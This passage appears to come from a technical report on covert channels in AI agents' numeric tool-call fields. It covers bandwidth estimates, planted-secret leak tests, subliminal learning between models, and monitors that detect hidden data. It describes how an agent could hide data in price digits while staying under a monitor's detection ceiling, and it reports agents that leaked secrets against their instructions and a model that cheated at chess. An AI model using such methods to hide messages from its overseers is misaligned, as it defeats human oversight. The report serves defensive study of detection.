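Here Tₛ is the average time the sender takes to set the variable, Tᵣ is the average time the receiver takes to read it and prepare for the next signal, and T_cs is the time the computer takes to switch from one program to the other. The number of bits per signal, b, is usually 1. The formula assumes the sender uses zeros and ones equally often. With the two calls above, the average duration is 1.5 seconds, so the rate is 0.667 bits per second. Millen's figure is 4% higher because the sender achieves the highest rate by using the short call about 62% of the time.

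Gligor's guide applies both methods to two channels in Secure Xenix. One uses the inode table, which holds records of the files in use. The sender either fills the table or leaves room in it, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. The four possible signals take 18, 18.2, 18.4 and 30 milliseconds. Millen's method gives 47.63 bits per second and the simpler formula gives 47.28, a difference of less than 1%.

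The other is the earlier example of a program that learns one bit by trying to delete a directory. A failed deletion took about three seconds on the test machine, and a successful one took less than a fifth of a second. The four signals therefore take 446, 468, 3,026 and 3,056 milliseconds. The simpler formula gives 0.572 bits per second. The guide prints 0.512 for Millen's method, which can't be right because the method gives the maximum rate, and a sender who uses zeros and ones equally often already achieves 0.572. The guide's own solution of the equation, x = 1.00051598 per millisecond, gives 0.744 bits per second. This correct figure is 30% above the simpler formula's because the best sender uses the slow signal only about one time in five.

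The gap between the methods can also be large when fields have many values. Suppose an agent has two tools, each with 100 equally acceptable values, and one takes 1 second and the other 2. Using all 200 possibilities equally often conveys 7.64 bits per call, or 5.10 bits per second. Millen's equation becomes 100/x + 100/x² = 1 and gives 6.66 bits per second. An agent that used only the fast tool would convey 6.64, so an analyst could ignore the slow one. Gligor similarly advises measuring the fastest of the operations that can use a channel, of which there were typically between ten and forty in Unix.

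Some channels do not fit a list of states. Shieh (1999), in *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*, points to counters, such as the number Unix gives each new process. The sender can raise a counter by any amount, but each step takes time, and sending n bits at once can take up to 2ⁿ − 1 steps. Kemmerer calculated the resulting bandwidth for a timing channel with a fixed overhead of one millisecond per message and steps of one microsecond. Sending one bit at a time gave 998 bits per second, eight at a time gave 6,369, and sixteen at a time gave only 243.

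An agent that writes a number into a field can send $42.99 as quickly as $42.01. For most numeric fields, the analyst can therefore find the channel's rate by simply dividing the bits per call by the time per call. If the agent signals through the number of calls it makes, larger numbers take longer to send.

### Worst cases and sums

The rates above assume that only the sender and the receiver are using the system, that nothing disturbs their signals, and that they lose no time in coordinating. Gligor defends these assumptions because a maximum rate has to hold under the conditions most favorable to the channel. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but a defender can't count on them to be running. Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration on a large computer at MIT under average load. Someone typed "trojan horse" into one process,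 and a little later another process typed the same words, with an occasional X where the primitive code had lost sync. A better code could have handled the errors.

Two of the assumptions nearly hold for agents. A stored price reaches the reader exactly as the agent wrote it, unless something alters it on the way. The sender and receiver also need little coordination, since the receiver can read a month of dated bookings at once. They don't have to take turns after each signal as they did in Xenix, so the switching time in Tsai and Gligor's formula disappears.

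The assumption about speed fits agents less well. Operating-system analysts assume that a Trojan horse repeats an operation as fast as the machine permits, but an agent usually makes a call when there is something to book. Millen (1987) separates bits per trial from bits per second because a receiver who looks rarely may learn a lot each time and still receive almost nothing per second. If a booking call takes one second and the agent can choose any value for the cents, the channel could carry 6.64 bits per second. At 100 bookings a day, it carries 0.008 bits per second. The lower figure applies only if something outside the agent limits the number of bookings, because a planted instruction could cause the agent to make more.

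Leaks from separate channels can add up, which Gligor calls aggregation. His rough rule sets the switching time to zero and adds the rates of channels that work in parallel. The US criteria dealt with channels one at a time and did not require adding them up. Doing so is essential for agents, because leaks add up across agents as well as across the fields of a call. Fifty agents that each leak one bit an hour give 50 bits an hour to a receiver who can read all their records.

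The sum is an upper limit, and Shieh shows how much lower the true figure can be. When a Unix program creates a file, the system checks several shared resources in a fixed order and reports only the first problem, so the receiver learns nothing about the resources after it. N resources therefore give only N + 1 possible answers, and each attempt conveys at most log₂(N + 1) bits. For three resources, that is two bits rather than three. A booking tool might check price, time and place the same way. Someone who sees only its error code could then learn at most two bits per call, while someone who sees the booking itself could learn the 38 bits calculated earlier.

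### Estimating a leak from logged calls

To measure how much information an agent actually conveys, rather than how much it could, a tester can plant a secret and try to recover it. In each session, the agent gets the same kind of task and a randomly drawn secret, such as whether the firm is short of cash. A test receiver, either a program or another model, sees only the numbers in the agent's tool calls and guesses the secret. The tester then counts how often each secret occurred with each guess, in a table with r rows and c columns, and uses those frequencies to calculate the mutual information between secret and guess.

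The result is too high on average, because chance alone makes a table uneven and the unevenness looks like a leak. The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction. An entropy calculated from N samples of a quantity with K possible values is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the rows plus the entropy of the columns minus the entropy of the whole table, which has rc cells. The three errors combine to

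(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

and the tester subtracts this amount from the estimate. Metere uses the same correction to score a monitor for agents' messages.

With a yes-or-no secret and a yes-or-no guess, 400 sessions are enough for most purposes, since the correction is only 0.002 bits. Suppose the test receiver is right in 240 of the 400 sessions, with the errors evenly spread. The uncorrected estimate is 0.029 bits per session and the corrected one is 0.027, or about 27 bits per thousand sessions. The correction removes the average error, but estimates still vary by chance from one experiment to the next. Even with no leak, about one experiment in twenty would give an uncorrected estimate above 0.007 bits, so a result that small is weak evidence of a leak.

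The same 400 sessions are too few for a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, such as a two-digit secret set against the cents of a price. The correction is then 17.7 bits, although two quantities with 100 values each can share at most 6.64 bits. Four hundred unrelated pairs scattered over 10,000 cells would show a little over four bits of mutual information, all of it spurious. Subtracting the correction gives about minus 13 bits, which is meaningless because the formula holds only when there are many samples per cell. Reducing the correction to 0.1 bits would take about 71,000 sessions, or nearly two years at 100 a day.

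Grouping the values reduces the amount of data needed. With ten groups on each side, the correction is 0.15 bits for 400 samples and 0.015 bits for 4,000. But grouping can hide a leak within the groups. A tester who groups prices by whole dollar will miss the leak if the secret affects only the cents.

The tester can also keep the table small by choosing a secret with only two values. If the table pairs that secret with 100 possible endings, the correction is 0.18 bits for 400 samples. The test receiver can bring the table back to two by two by turning all the digits in a session's calls into one guess. If the receiver needs training, the tester has to train it on other sessions; otherwise it may memorise chance patterns in the data and appear to find a leak.

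Any such result is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The guess depends on the secret only through the numbers, so it can't contain more information about the secret than the numbers do. A better receiver, or one that had agreed on a code with the agent, might read far more from the same calls. If the test receiver does no better than chance, this shows only that it could not find a leak in these tasks. In the example, the test gives a lower bound of 0.027 bits per session, and counting the free cents gives an upper bound of 6.64 bits per price. Better test receivers would raise the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound requires restricting the numbers.

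### The current US control

The security catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute, still includes covert channel analysis, as control SC-31. The text reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31* requires an organisation to identify the aspects of communication within a system that could serve as covert storage or timing channels, and to estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three optional enhancements add testing some of the channels to see which are exploitable, reducing the maximum bandwidth to a value the organisation sets, and measuring the bandwidth of chosen channels in the working system. None of NIST's low, moderate or high baselines includes the control, so most organisations will do this analysis only if they choose to. NIST recommends it where information might cross between security domains without permission, such as in a system that holds export-controlled data and also connects to outside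 networks. An agent that reads private accounts and sends bookings to other companies fits that description.

To find covert channels, an operator could use a matrix that includes stored values, has a row for each model, and treats permitted fields as possible channels. To measure them, the operator would count the free values in each field, add up the bits across fields and agents, and multiply by the number of calls the system permits. Millen's equations are worth using only where the choice of call changes how long the call takes.

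NIST expects developers to be best placed to identify potential channels, but with agents that knowledge is divided: the operator knows which private records the agent can read, the tool's supplier knows what the tool stores and who can see it, and the model's developer may be a third company that knows neither. Planted-secret tests cover NIST's enhancement on exploitability. To measure a leak in the working system, an operator would have to plant harmless test secrets in live sessions and record them separately, because ordinary logs rarely show what information influenced a number.

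## What is known about language models passing information through numbers?

Counting free values gives an upper limit on how much information an agent's numbers could carry. The main evidence that real models' numbers do carry information comes from experiments without tools or payments. In these experiments, one language model, the teacher, writes lists of numbers, and a second model, the student, trains on them. Cloud, Le and colleagues first posted such an experiment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They named this transmission of traits subliminal learning.

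### The number-sequence experiment

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with one trait added. Researchers usually add the trait through a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation, which might tell the model that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue a list of numbers. A typical prompt in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has five three-digit numbers and a request for up to ten more, with no other text. A filter discards every reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format. The student starts as a copy of the same base model, never sees the instruction about owls, and trains on the remaining prompts and replies. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

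Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the paper, a student model trained on its teacher's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not produce the preference by itself. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. When the teacher was misaligned, its student also produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed all numbers with negative associations.

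Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across all the replies of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano. This kept every number but destroyed their order and the link between prompt and reply. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) write in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the shuffling sharply reduced the effect. The student's base model also mattered. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Alibaba's Qwen.

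The teacher's numbers depended on a sentence in its context that had nothing to do with the task. This matters for hidden channels because an agent that books couriers also has plenty of unrelated text in its context, such as emails and account balances. But the experiment is a poor model of two agents conspiring, because nobody asked the teacher to convey anything and it didn't choose a message. The student acquires the preference for owls because training on the numbers changes its weights, the internal values that determine how it responds. It doesn't work out the preference by looking at the numbers, so a courier firm that only looked at an agent's prices would learn nothing in this way.

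### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes a model's weights in small steps that make the training examples more probable. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) give a version in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* in which one sufficiently small step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

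A derivation by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, helps to explain this. In their set-up the trait is a known vector, Δ, which they add to the teacher's internal activations. The student is the same model with a vector of its own that starts at zero. If Δ is small, the student's first step points in the direction FΔ. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each possible change to the model alters its predictions in the number task. The part of the step that points along Δ is proportional to

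ΔᵀFΔ ≥ 0

This cannot be negative, because F is an average of squared sensitivities. The same algebra works when Δ is a small difference in weights. The first step therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher unless the trait has no effect on the numbers the teacher would write.

The argument applies only to models with a common starting point, because Δ is not small for two models that began with different random weights. It also does not predict how much of the trait the student picks up. F magnifies some directions and shrinks others, and Chen and colleagues found that the first step matched Δ poorly and that recovering Δ took many steps.

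### How many numbers it takes

Even with many training steps, the result depended on the data the student received. When Chen and colleagues gave students the teacher's full probabilities for each next token (a short piece of text), a few hundred sequences were enough to recover Δ almost perfectly. Students that received only the numbers the teacher wrote fell well short even after tens of thousands of sequences. Each written number is one random draw from a distribution that the trait has shifted slightly, and repeated training steps amplify the noise in those draws. New replies to old prompts helped as much as replies to new prompts.

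A courier firm sees prices but not the model's probabilities for them, so only the result for written numbers applies to it. One of Feng and colleagues' main datasets has 25,800 sequences, or up to 258,000 numbers. With 1,000 possible values each, these numbers could carry about 2.6 million bits, while identifying one animal out of 16 takes four bits. An agent that makes 100 bookings a day, with three numbers in each, would need more than two years to write 258,000 numbers. A company that trained a model on the pooled records of 860 such agents would have that many in a day.

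Training is probably a wasteful way to read the numbers, though. A receiver with a copy of the teacher's model could instead calculate how probable the numbers are under each candidate trait. Dubiński and colleagues did a similar calculation in one experiment, but only to select the replies most typical of their teacher before training on them.

### Disputed replications

Researchers disagreed during 2026 about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that it depends on LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (sizes of the add-on) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of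 its answers under that prompt, but in 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

Feng and colleagues attributed the peak at middling ranks to training every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that loved cats, the student named the cat 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time when they trained all its weights. Training all the weights also worked with 500,000 sequences. The extra sequences had to be new. At higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800.

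LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues also produced it without LoRA in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The finding about context still holds, because Feng and colleagues used the same default system prompt in training and testing. The same file of numbers can therefore have almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another, and nobody can tell which from the file alone.

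Traits can sometimes pass between different base models. Tang and colleagues counted the runs in which a student favoured the animal more than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without that preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
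| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Far fewer such runs would be expected by chance, so the two models do not strictly need a common starting point, but most of the effect disappears without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language. Agents can easily share a starting point, since a later run of the same model, or a second agent built on it, has exactly the same one.

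### Where the signal is

Researchers have not settled which features of the numbers carry the trait. An early proposal was that the word "owl" and certain numbers are entangled inside the model, so making one more probable also makes the other more probable. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues still found the effect after excluding the entangled numbers. Schrodi and colleagues pointed instead to divergence tokens, the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different things. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving those places out of the student's training mostly removes the effect.

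Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for how the trait passes from teacher to student. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the instruction in place, nearly all of the effect disappeared. For four of the 16 animals they tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector did not make the model favour the animal, and the students did not pick up the preference either. This explanation also covers why changing the base model matters, because two models represent the same trait differently. Adding OLMo's own vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written with the same traits.

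Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce the effect. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then made artificial replies by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The artificial replies kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A monitor that compares how often numbers occur might therefore detect some of the signal in some models. In others, most of the signal depends on the order of the numbers or on their relation to the prompt. The shuffling test suggests that GPT-4.1 nano is one of these.

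### More than a favourite animal

A preference for owls is a simple trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that these tests cannot show whether the student has learned the preference or only the concept of owls. If it has learned only the concept, a student whose teacher hated owls might name them just as often.

Dubiński and colleagues tested harder cases. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never to prompts with male names or no names. Another teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered towards cheating.

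In both experiments, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which someone reading the numbers would not have. Dubiński and colleagues also tested the French rule with written numbers alone. The rule still transferred, but very slowly. Training took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, and the rate of French answers reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% at the end.

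*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which a hidden trait of a judge model reaches a student model through scores. The student writes its own answers, and the judge gives each one a single score. A score resembles a numeric field more closely than a list of arbitrary numbers does, because it serves a purpose and the judge still has some freedom in choosing it.

Someone who controls the student may be able to find such a trait after training. Egan and colleagues train the same base model separately on several unrelated datasets from one teacher and look for a weight change that is nearly the same each time. In tests with animal preferences, this revealed the animal without anyone specifying what to look for. The method requires access to the weights, so it would help a company that trains models on agents' records, but not an operator who only sees the calls.

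### What ordinary messages reveal

In a setting closer to an agent's actual work, Pandey and colleagues measured how much a model's routine messages reveal to someone who only reads them. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read incident records and wrote short messages that sent each incident to one of 16 destinations. The records also contained administrative fields that the task did not need. The model's instructions were to report the type of fault, its severity and a short summary, and not to disclose the administrative fields. The private fact was one bit from those fields, equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every destination, so knowing the right destination did not help anyone guess it.

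The researchers used the model's own probabilities for its messages to estimate how much each message revealed about the private bit. The average was 0.262 bits with no intent to hide anything, and 0.737 bits when the prompt asked for the administrative fields. Part of the leak occurred because the model disobeyed its instructions. It stated at least one administrative value in 18.8% of the messages, compared with 61.1% when the prompt asked for them. Each message can reveal at most one bit, so those 18.8% account for at most 0.188 bits of the average. If the 0.262 and 18.8% figures are accurate, at least 0.07 bits of the average came from the wording or choice of detail in messages that stated none of the values.

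The estimate is for a reader who knows the model's probabilities and the full set of possible records, so an ordinary recipient would usually learn less. The model is also very small by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might obey the instruction more often. But greater capability can also make leaks more likely. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of agents built on leading models came to convey a secret through monitored text, even though their instructions forbade it.

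### Amounts, times and coordinates

None of these studies measures what the amounts, times or coordinates in an agent's tool calls reveal. The subliminal learning experiments use numbers but no payment or booking tools, and Pandey and colleagues study written messages. The agents in AgentTell choose among links rather than numbers.

The number-sequence experiments could overstate or understate how much tool calls reveal. In the experiments, the teacher can choose almost any three-digit number, whereas a payment often has to match an invoice. The teacher's trait also stays the same through thousands of replies, while a firm's bank balance may change every week, so a reader has fewer calls to average over to reduce the noise. However, a low bank balance gives an agent a reason to offer less, while a love of owls gives it no reason to prefer one number to another. A price could therefore reveal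 far more about the balance than a list of arbitrary numbers reveals about a love of owls.

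## Can a monitor tell that numbers carry a message?

Hiding information in numbers can change how often each value occurs. Given the usual frequencies, a monitor can look for this change without decoding the message. Its two hypotheses are that the numbers come from the innocent distribution, P, or that they come from a different distribution, Q, produced by the hidden message. The monitor decides in advance which results will set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate, α, is the chance of an alarm when the numbers come from P, and the detection rate is the chance of an alarm when they come from Q.

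### Cachin's criterion and the detection ceiling

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring how well a hidden message blends in by the relative entropy between the two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the possible values, and p and q are a value's probabilities under P and Q. Relative entropy is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Cachin calls a way of hiding messages ε-secure if D(P‖Q) is at most ε.

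Mohamed Ghanem's *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* uses this criterion to limit what any monitor of agents can achieve. Let δ be the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. An alarm is an event, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits δ to √(D(P‖Q)/2). Therefore

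detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

This ceiling applies to every test that uses the same observations, however capable the model that runs it. With ε at 0.005 nats, the detection rate can be at most five percentage points above the false-alarm rate. This limit on ε covers all the observations behind a decision, so if a decision rests on 10,000 independent calls, the agent has to keep the average below half a millionth of a nat per call. Ghanem shows that if the monitor sees only an independently chosen fraction ρ of the calls, ε shrinks to at most ρε, so seeing a quarter of them halves the ceiling.

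### Fifteen last digits

In an earlier example, the last digit of a price was 0 in 55% of innocent cases, and each other digit occurred 5% of the time. Suppose an agent puts encrypted data in that digit. Encrypted data look random, so each of the ten digits now occurs 10% of the time. Zeros become much rarer and every other digit becomes twice as common, which gives

D(P‖Q) = 0.55 ln 5.5 + 0.45 ln 0.5 = 0.63 nats

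The number of values a monitor needs is roughly

n ≈ ln(1/α) / D(Q‖P)

with the distributions in the opposite order, because the values in front of the monitor now come from Q. Here D(Q‖P) is 0.453 nats. For one false alarm in 1,000, n is 6.91/0.453, or about 15.

The best test counts how many prices end in zero. A monitor that raises an alarm when two or fewer of 15 prices end in zero flags innocent prices 1.1 times in 1,000 and prices with encrypted last digits 82% of the time. With 25 prices and a limit of five zeros, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.4 in 1,000 and the detection rate rises to 97%.

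This test is useless if the innocent digits are already uniform, because replacing them with encrypted data leaves their frequencies unchanged. It also fails against an agent that reproduces the innocent frequencies exactly, though this limits the agent to the 2.42 bits per digit calculated earlier. In both cases ε is zero, so the monitor does no better than raising alarms at random.

The test also depends on comparing each batch with similar data. One of the two suppliers in the earlier example had evenly spread last digits. Fifteen prices in a row from that supplier look exactly like encrypted data even when they carry no message, so the monitor would flag 82% of such batches. Sorting the prices by supplier removes these false alarms, but the test then can't detect a message hidden in that supplier's prices.

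### Long observation

An agent could avoid attention by hiding data in only a fraction f of its digits. When f is small, the relative entropy per call is about

D ≈ f²χ²/2, where χ² = Σ (q − p)²/p

and q is the distribution of the hidden data alone. In the last-digit example, χ² is 0.82. Because f is squared, an agent that uses half as many digits leaves a quarter of the evidence. Over n independent calls, the evidence adds up to nf²χ²/2. To keep this total below a fixed ε, the agent has to reduce f in proportion to 1/√n. The number of calls it can use, nf, therefore grows only as √n. Steganographers call this the square-root law.

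With ε at 0.005, the agent could use about one call in 100, 11 in 10,000 or 111 in a million. The usable share shrinks as calls accumulate, so a monitor that watches for longer is more likely to catch an agent that leaks at a steady rate. If the agent hides data in one digit in ten, a monitor needs about 1,900 prices to catch it 80% of the time with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. Collecting them takes 19 days at 100 calls a day. If the agent uses one digit in a hundred, it takes more than five years.

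An agent that matches P exactly leaves no evidence in any call, so the square-root law doesn't limit it, and it can hide the same number of bits in every call indefinitely. Ghanem predicts a "detection-capacity frontier", a rate of hidden communication below which no test does better than chance. A fixed frontier exists for an agent that can match P, but for one that can't, the undetectable rate per call keeps falling as the monitor collects more data.

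Detecting a message by collecting more data also requires an accurate estimate of P. Suppose the monitor's estimate is that 55% of innocent prices end in zero, when the true figure is 52%. After about 2,600 prices, a test set for one false alarm in 1,000 will flag an innocent agent half the time. With more data, that rate approaches 100%.

### A million calls a day

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms on a busy platform. If the platform handles a million calls a day and the monitor makes a decision after each one, a rate of one in 1,000 means about 1,000 false alarms a day.

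Testing separate batches of 15 prices cuts the number of decisions to about 67,000 and the false alarms to about 74. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common hidden messages are. If one batch in 10,000 contains a message, there are about seven a day. The monitor catches five or six of them, so only about one alarm in 14 is real. Using batches of 25 raises this to about one in five.

An investigator also cannot easily tell which alarms are real. All the flagged prices were acceptable, and if the hidden data are encrypted, nobody can read them to confirm they exist.

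### What gave network channels away

Security researchers have already studied this question for the numbers in internet traffic. A connection under TCP, the protocol that most internet connections have used, begins with an initial sequence number, and its packets can also include a timestamp. Murdoch and Lewis's *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP* showed that the real values of these fields have enough structure for a monitor to distinguish them from ciphertext efficiently and reliably. Many people had assumed that the fields were random enough to hide encrypted data.

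Murdoch and Lewis found that structure by reading the specifications and the source code of open operating systems. A specification may allow almost any sequence number, but each operating system generates its numbers in a particular way. In their slides for the talk *Covert channels in TCP/IP*, they therefore assume that the warden knows which operating system the sender runs. According to a talk summary from 22C3, the 2005 Chaos Communication Congress, several schemes that followed only the specification were broken using this knowledge. One was Nushu, which had been presented at the congress a year earlier.

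Zander (2010), in *Performance of Selected Noisy Covert Channels and Their Countermeasures in IP Networks*, reviews other tests of this kind. Tumoian and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next sequence number for each operating system, then compared its predictions with the numbers that computers actually sent. After more than 100 consecutive numbers, it detected a hidden channel with 99% accuracy. (Even so, an error rate of 1% on innocent connections would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million.)

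For timestamps, Hintz proposed one test for slow networks and another for fast ones. On a slow network, the last bit of an ordinary timestamp is not very random, so too much randomness reveals the hidden data. On a fast network, an ordinary connection sends at least one packet per clock tick and so uses nearly every timestamp. A connection hiding data in the last bit must skip ticks that end in the wrong bit, so it uses only about half the timestamps.

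But the sender can also study the generator. The 22C3 summary describes improved schemes that are based on how operating systems produce their numbers and are much harder to detect. Zander concluded that when hidden data have the same distribution as real sequence numbers, a warden can detect them reliably only by catching the sender embedding them. Zander also notes that detection is hard when normal behaviour varies a lot.

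### An agent's normal numbers

The language model, together with everything in its context, plays the role of the operating system's number generator. Models produce some numbers much more often than others. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked open models for a random integer in a given range and added up the probabilities they gave to each integer's usual spellings, which avoids the sampling error of counting replies. Ansari compared 15 base models, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. In all 15 pairs, the instruction-tuned model's distribution was further from uniform.

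As with the price digits, entropy limits what a model could hide in one such number while looking normal. A uniform choice from 1 to 30 would have 4.91 bits. The figures below are for instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Most likely number from 1 to 30 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | under 0.01 bits |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15 | 0.07 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | 17 | 0.15 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 2.7 bits |
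| OLMo 2 7B | 17 | 3.7 bits |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 17 | 4.6 bits |

When Ansari asked for a number from 1 to 100, the typical tuned model also avoided round numbers and the ends of the range, almost never giving 1 or any multiple of 10. Encrypted data hidden in an agent's made-up "random" reference numbers would therefore be too evenly spread to look like the agent's usual choices, much as it would be in a computer's sequence numbers. If 20 numbers from 1 to 100 are uniformly random, there is a 90% chance that at least one is among the 11 that such a model avoids.

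*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), a study of models as random number generators, found that these habits persisted even at very high temperatures, settings that make a model's choices more random. It also found the same favourites in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as others had found in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The habits also appear when a model does not have a free choice. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gave six open models arithmetic and other numerical tasks whose correct answers used every digit equally often, and the digits in the models' answers were still skewed.

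A monitor can't use one baseline for all models, though, or even for one model in all situations. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured how three closely related Qwen models choose numbers from 1 to 30. Two of them gave 17 a probability of about 80%, while the third divided almost all its probability between 15 and 17. The wording of the request and the text before the answer also affected their choices. In another test, with numbers from 1 to 40, Qwen3-4B answered 17 in 2% of its replies to the 16 wordings that qualified. This rose to 77% when Huang and Liu switched off a single neuron. A model update could therefore unintentionally change the numbers an agent picks most often.

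A model may avoid round numbers when asked for a random number but prefer them when asked for advice. In *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026), four OpenAI models recommended investment portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. The models filled in a structured form that included a percentage for each product, which is closer to a tool call than a request for a random number is. Between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, although the instructions did not ask for this.

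The pattern changed again when Ross and Lo required the three GPT-5.4 models to search the web first, with the share of multiples of 5 falling from 89–97% to 63–69%. A monitor that had learned what was normal from the records without searches could therefore wrongly flag an agent that had only looked up interest rates. If the percentages were independent, a test set for one false alarm in 1,000 would need somewhere between 10 and 50 of them to make this mistake.

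The monitor may even get a different baseline if it runs the same model on another machine. Ansari compared two computers that used different number formats. Their results usually agreed closely, but when two answers were almost tied, rounding differences could change which one the model gave. The machines disagreed in 8 of 125 cases when the models were set to always give their most likely answer. A monitor that reran the agent's model and flagged every mismatch would therefore raise false alarms over rounding differences.

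One remedy is to measure the baseline within the task. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes estimating a model's number bias by averaging its probabilities over many differently worded requests for a random number. In one version, the task's instructions come before each request, because the bias may vary by task. An operator could add the request to the agent's real booking instructions, but would need access to the model's probabilities or enough repeated runs to estimate them.

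But a model is a less trustworthy reference than an operating system. The sequence-number schemes added hidden data to the output of a generator that did not itself leak, so the original generator still showed what normal output looked like. If a planted instruction makes an agent leak information, the operator can similarly rerun the model without the instruction and compare. But if the model learned to leak in training, the reruns will leak too. Past records have the same weakness, because an agent that has leaked since its first day has no clean records. And if an agent's ordinary reasoning lets a low bank balance influence its prices, the leak is part of its normal behaviour.

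### Why auditing failed in 1993

In theory, detailed records could make up for a poor baseline. The US criteria for trusted computers required a secure system to be able to record the events that programs might use for a covert storage channel. Gligor treats this as a deterrent, because users may leave a channel alone if they know that someone will notice. However, the criteria did not require anyone to turn the recording on.

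Gligor sets three requirements for a useful audit. The records must show each use of the channel and who sent and received. Users must not be able to get around the audit, and it must not flag innocent activity as covert use. Operating systems had trouble with all three. The same operation could be an innocent file access or part of a signal, depending on its parameters and the state of the system. Some operations could both change and read a variable, so the auditor could not always tell the sender from the receiver. Audit records also usually left out the variable that carried the signal.

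Even a complete record would not show what had leaked, because the sender could encrypt the data first. An auditor also couldn't distinguish real data from noise. Only an unbroken run of zeros or ones was certain to be noise, and users could exploit even that by covertly using several channels at once so that each appeared to carry only noise. Gligor adds that people may prefer noisy channels, such as those in identifiers, because auditors are less likely to recognise their use correctly.

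An operator of agents has better records. The log of a tool call contains the number and often shows which agent sent it and which service received it. But it rarely shows what influenced the choice of number, so the operator still can't distinguish covert use from innocent use. Recording how much freedom the agent had in choosing each field's value, and what it had read, would help an auditor look for a connection between the two, but would also create another copy of the private data.

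### Looking for connections

Ghanem's detector looks for such connections between agents. It is designed for platforms where agents from different companies interact, so it uses only their messages, tool calls and timing. Ghanem's example is suppliers' agents that secretly agree on who will win each auction. A single bid can look reasonable even when the pattern across many auctions does not.

The detector uses five kinds of evidence. It estimates the mutual information between what agents write and who wins, over many runs. It shuffles the agents' identities to see whether the real pairing of agents and outcomes is unusual. The other three are shifts in the distribution of words, the timing of messages, and patterns in tool calls, including the entropy of their arguments. A trained classifier combines all five into one score. The detector sets its alarm threshold from control sessions designed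 to contain no collusion. For a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only one control session in 1,000 may score above the threshold.

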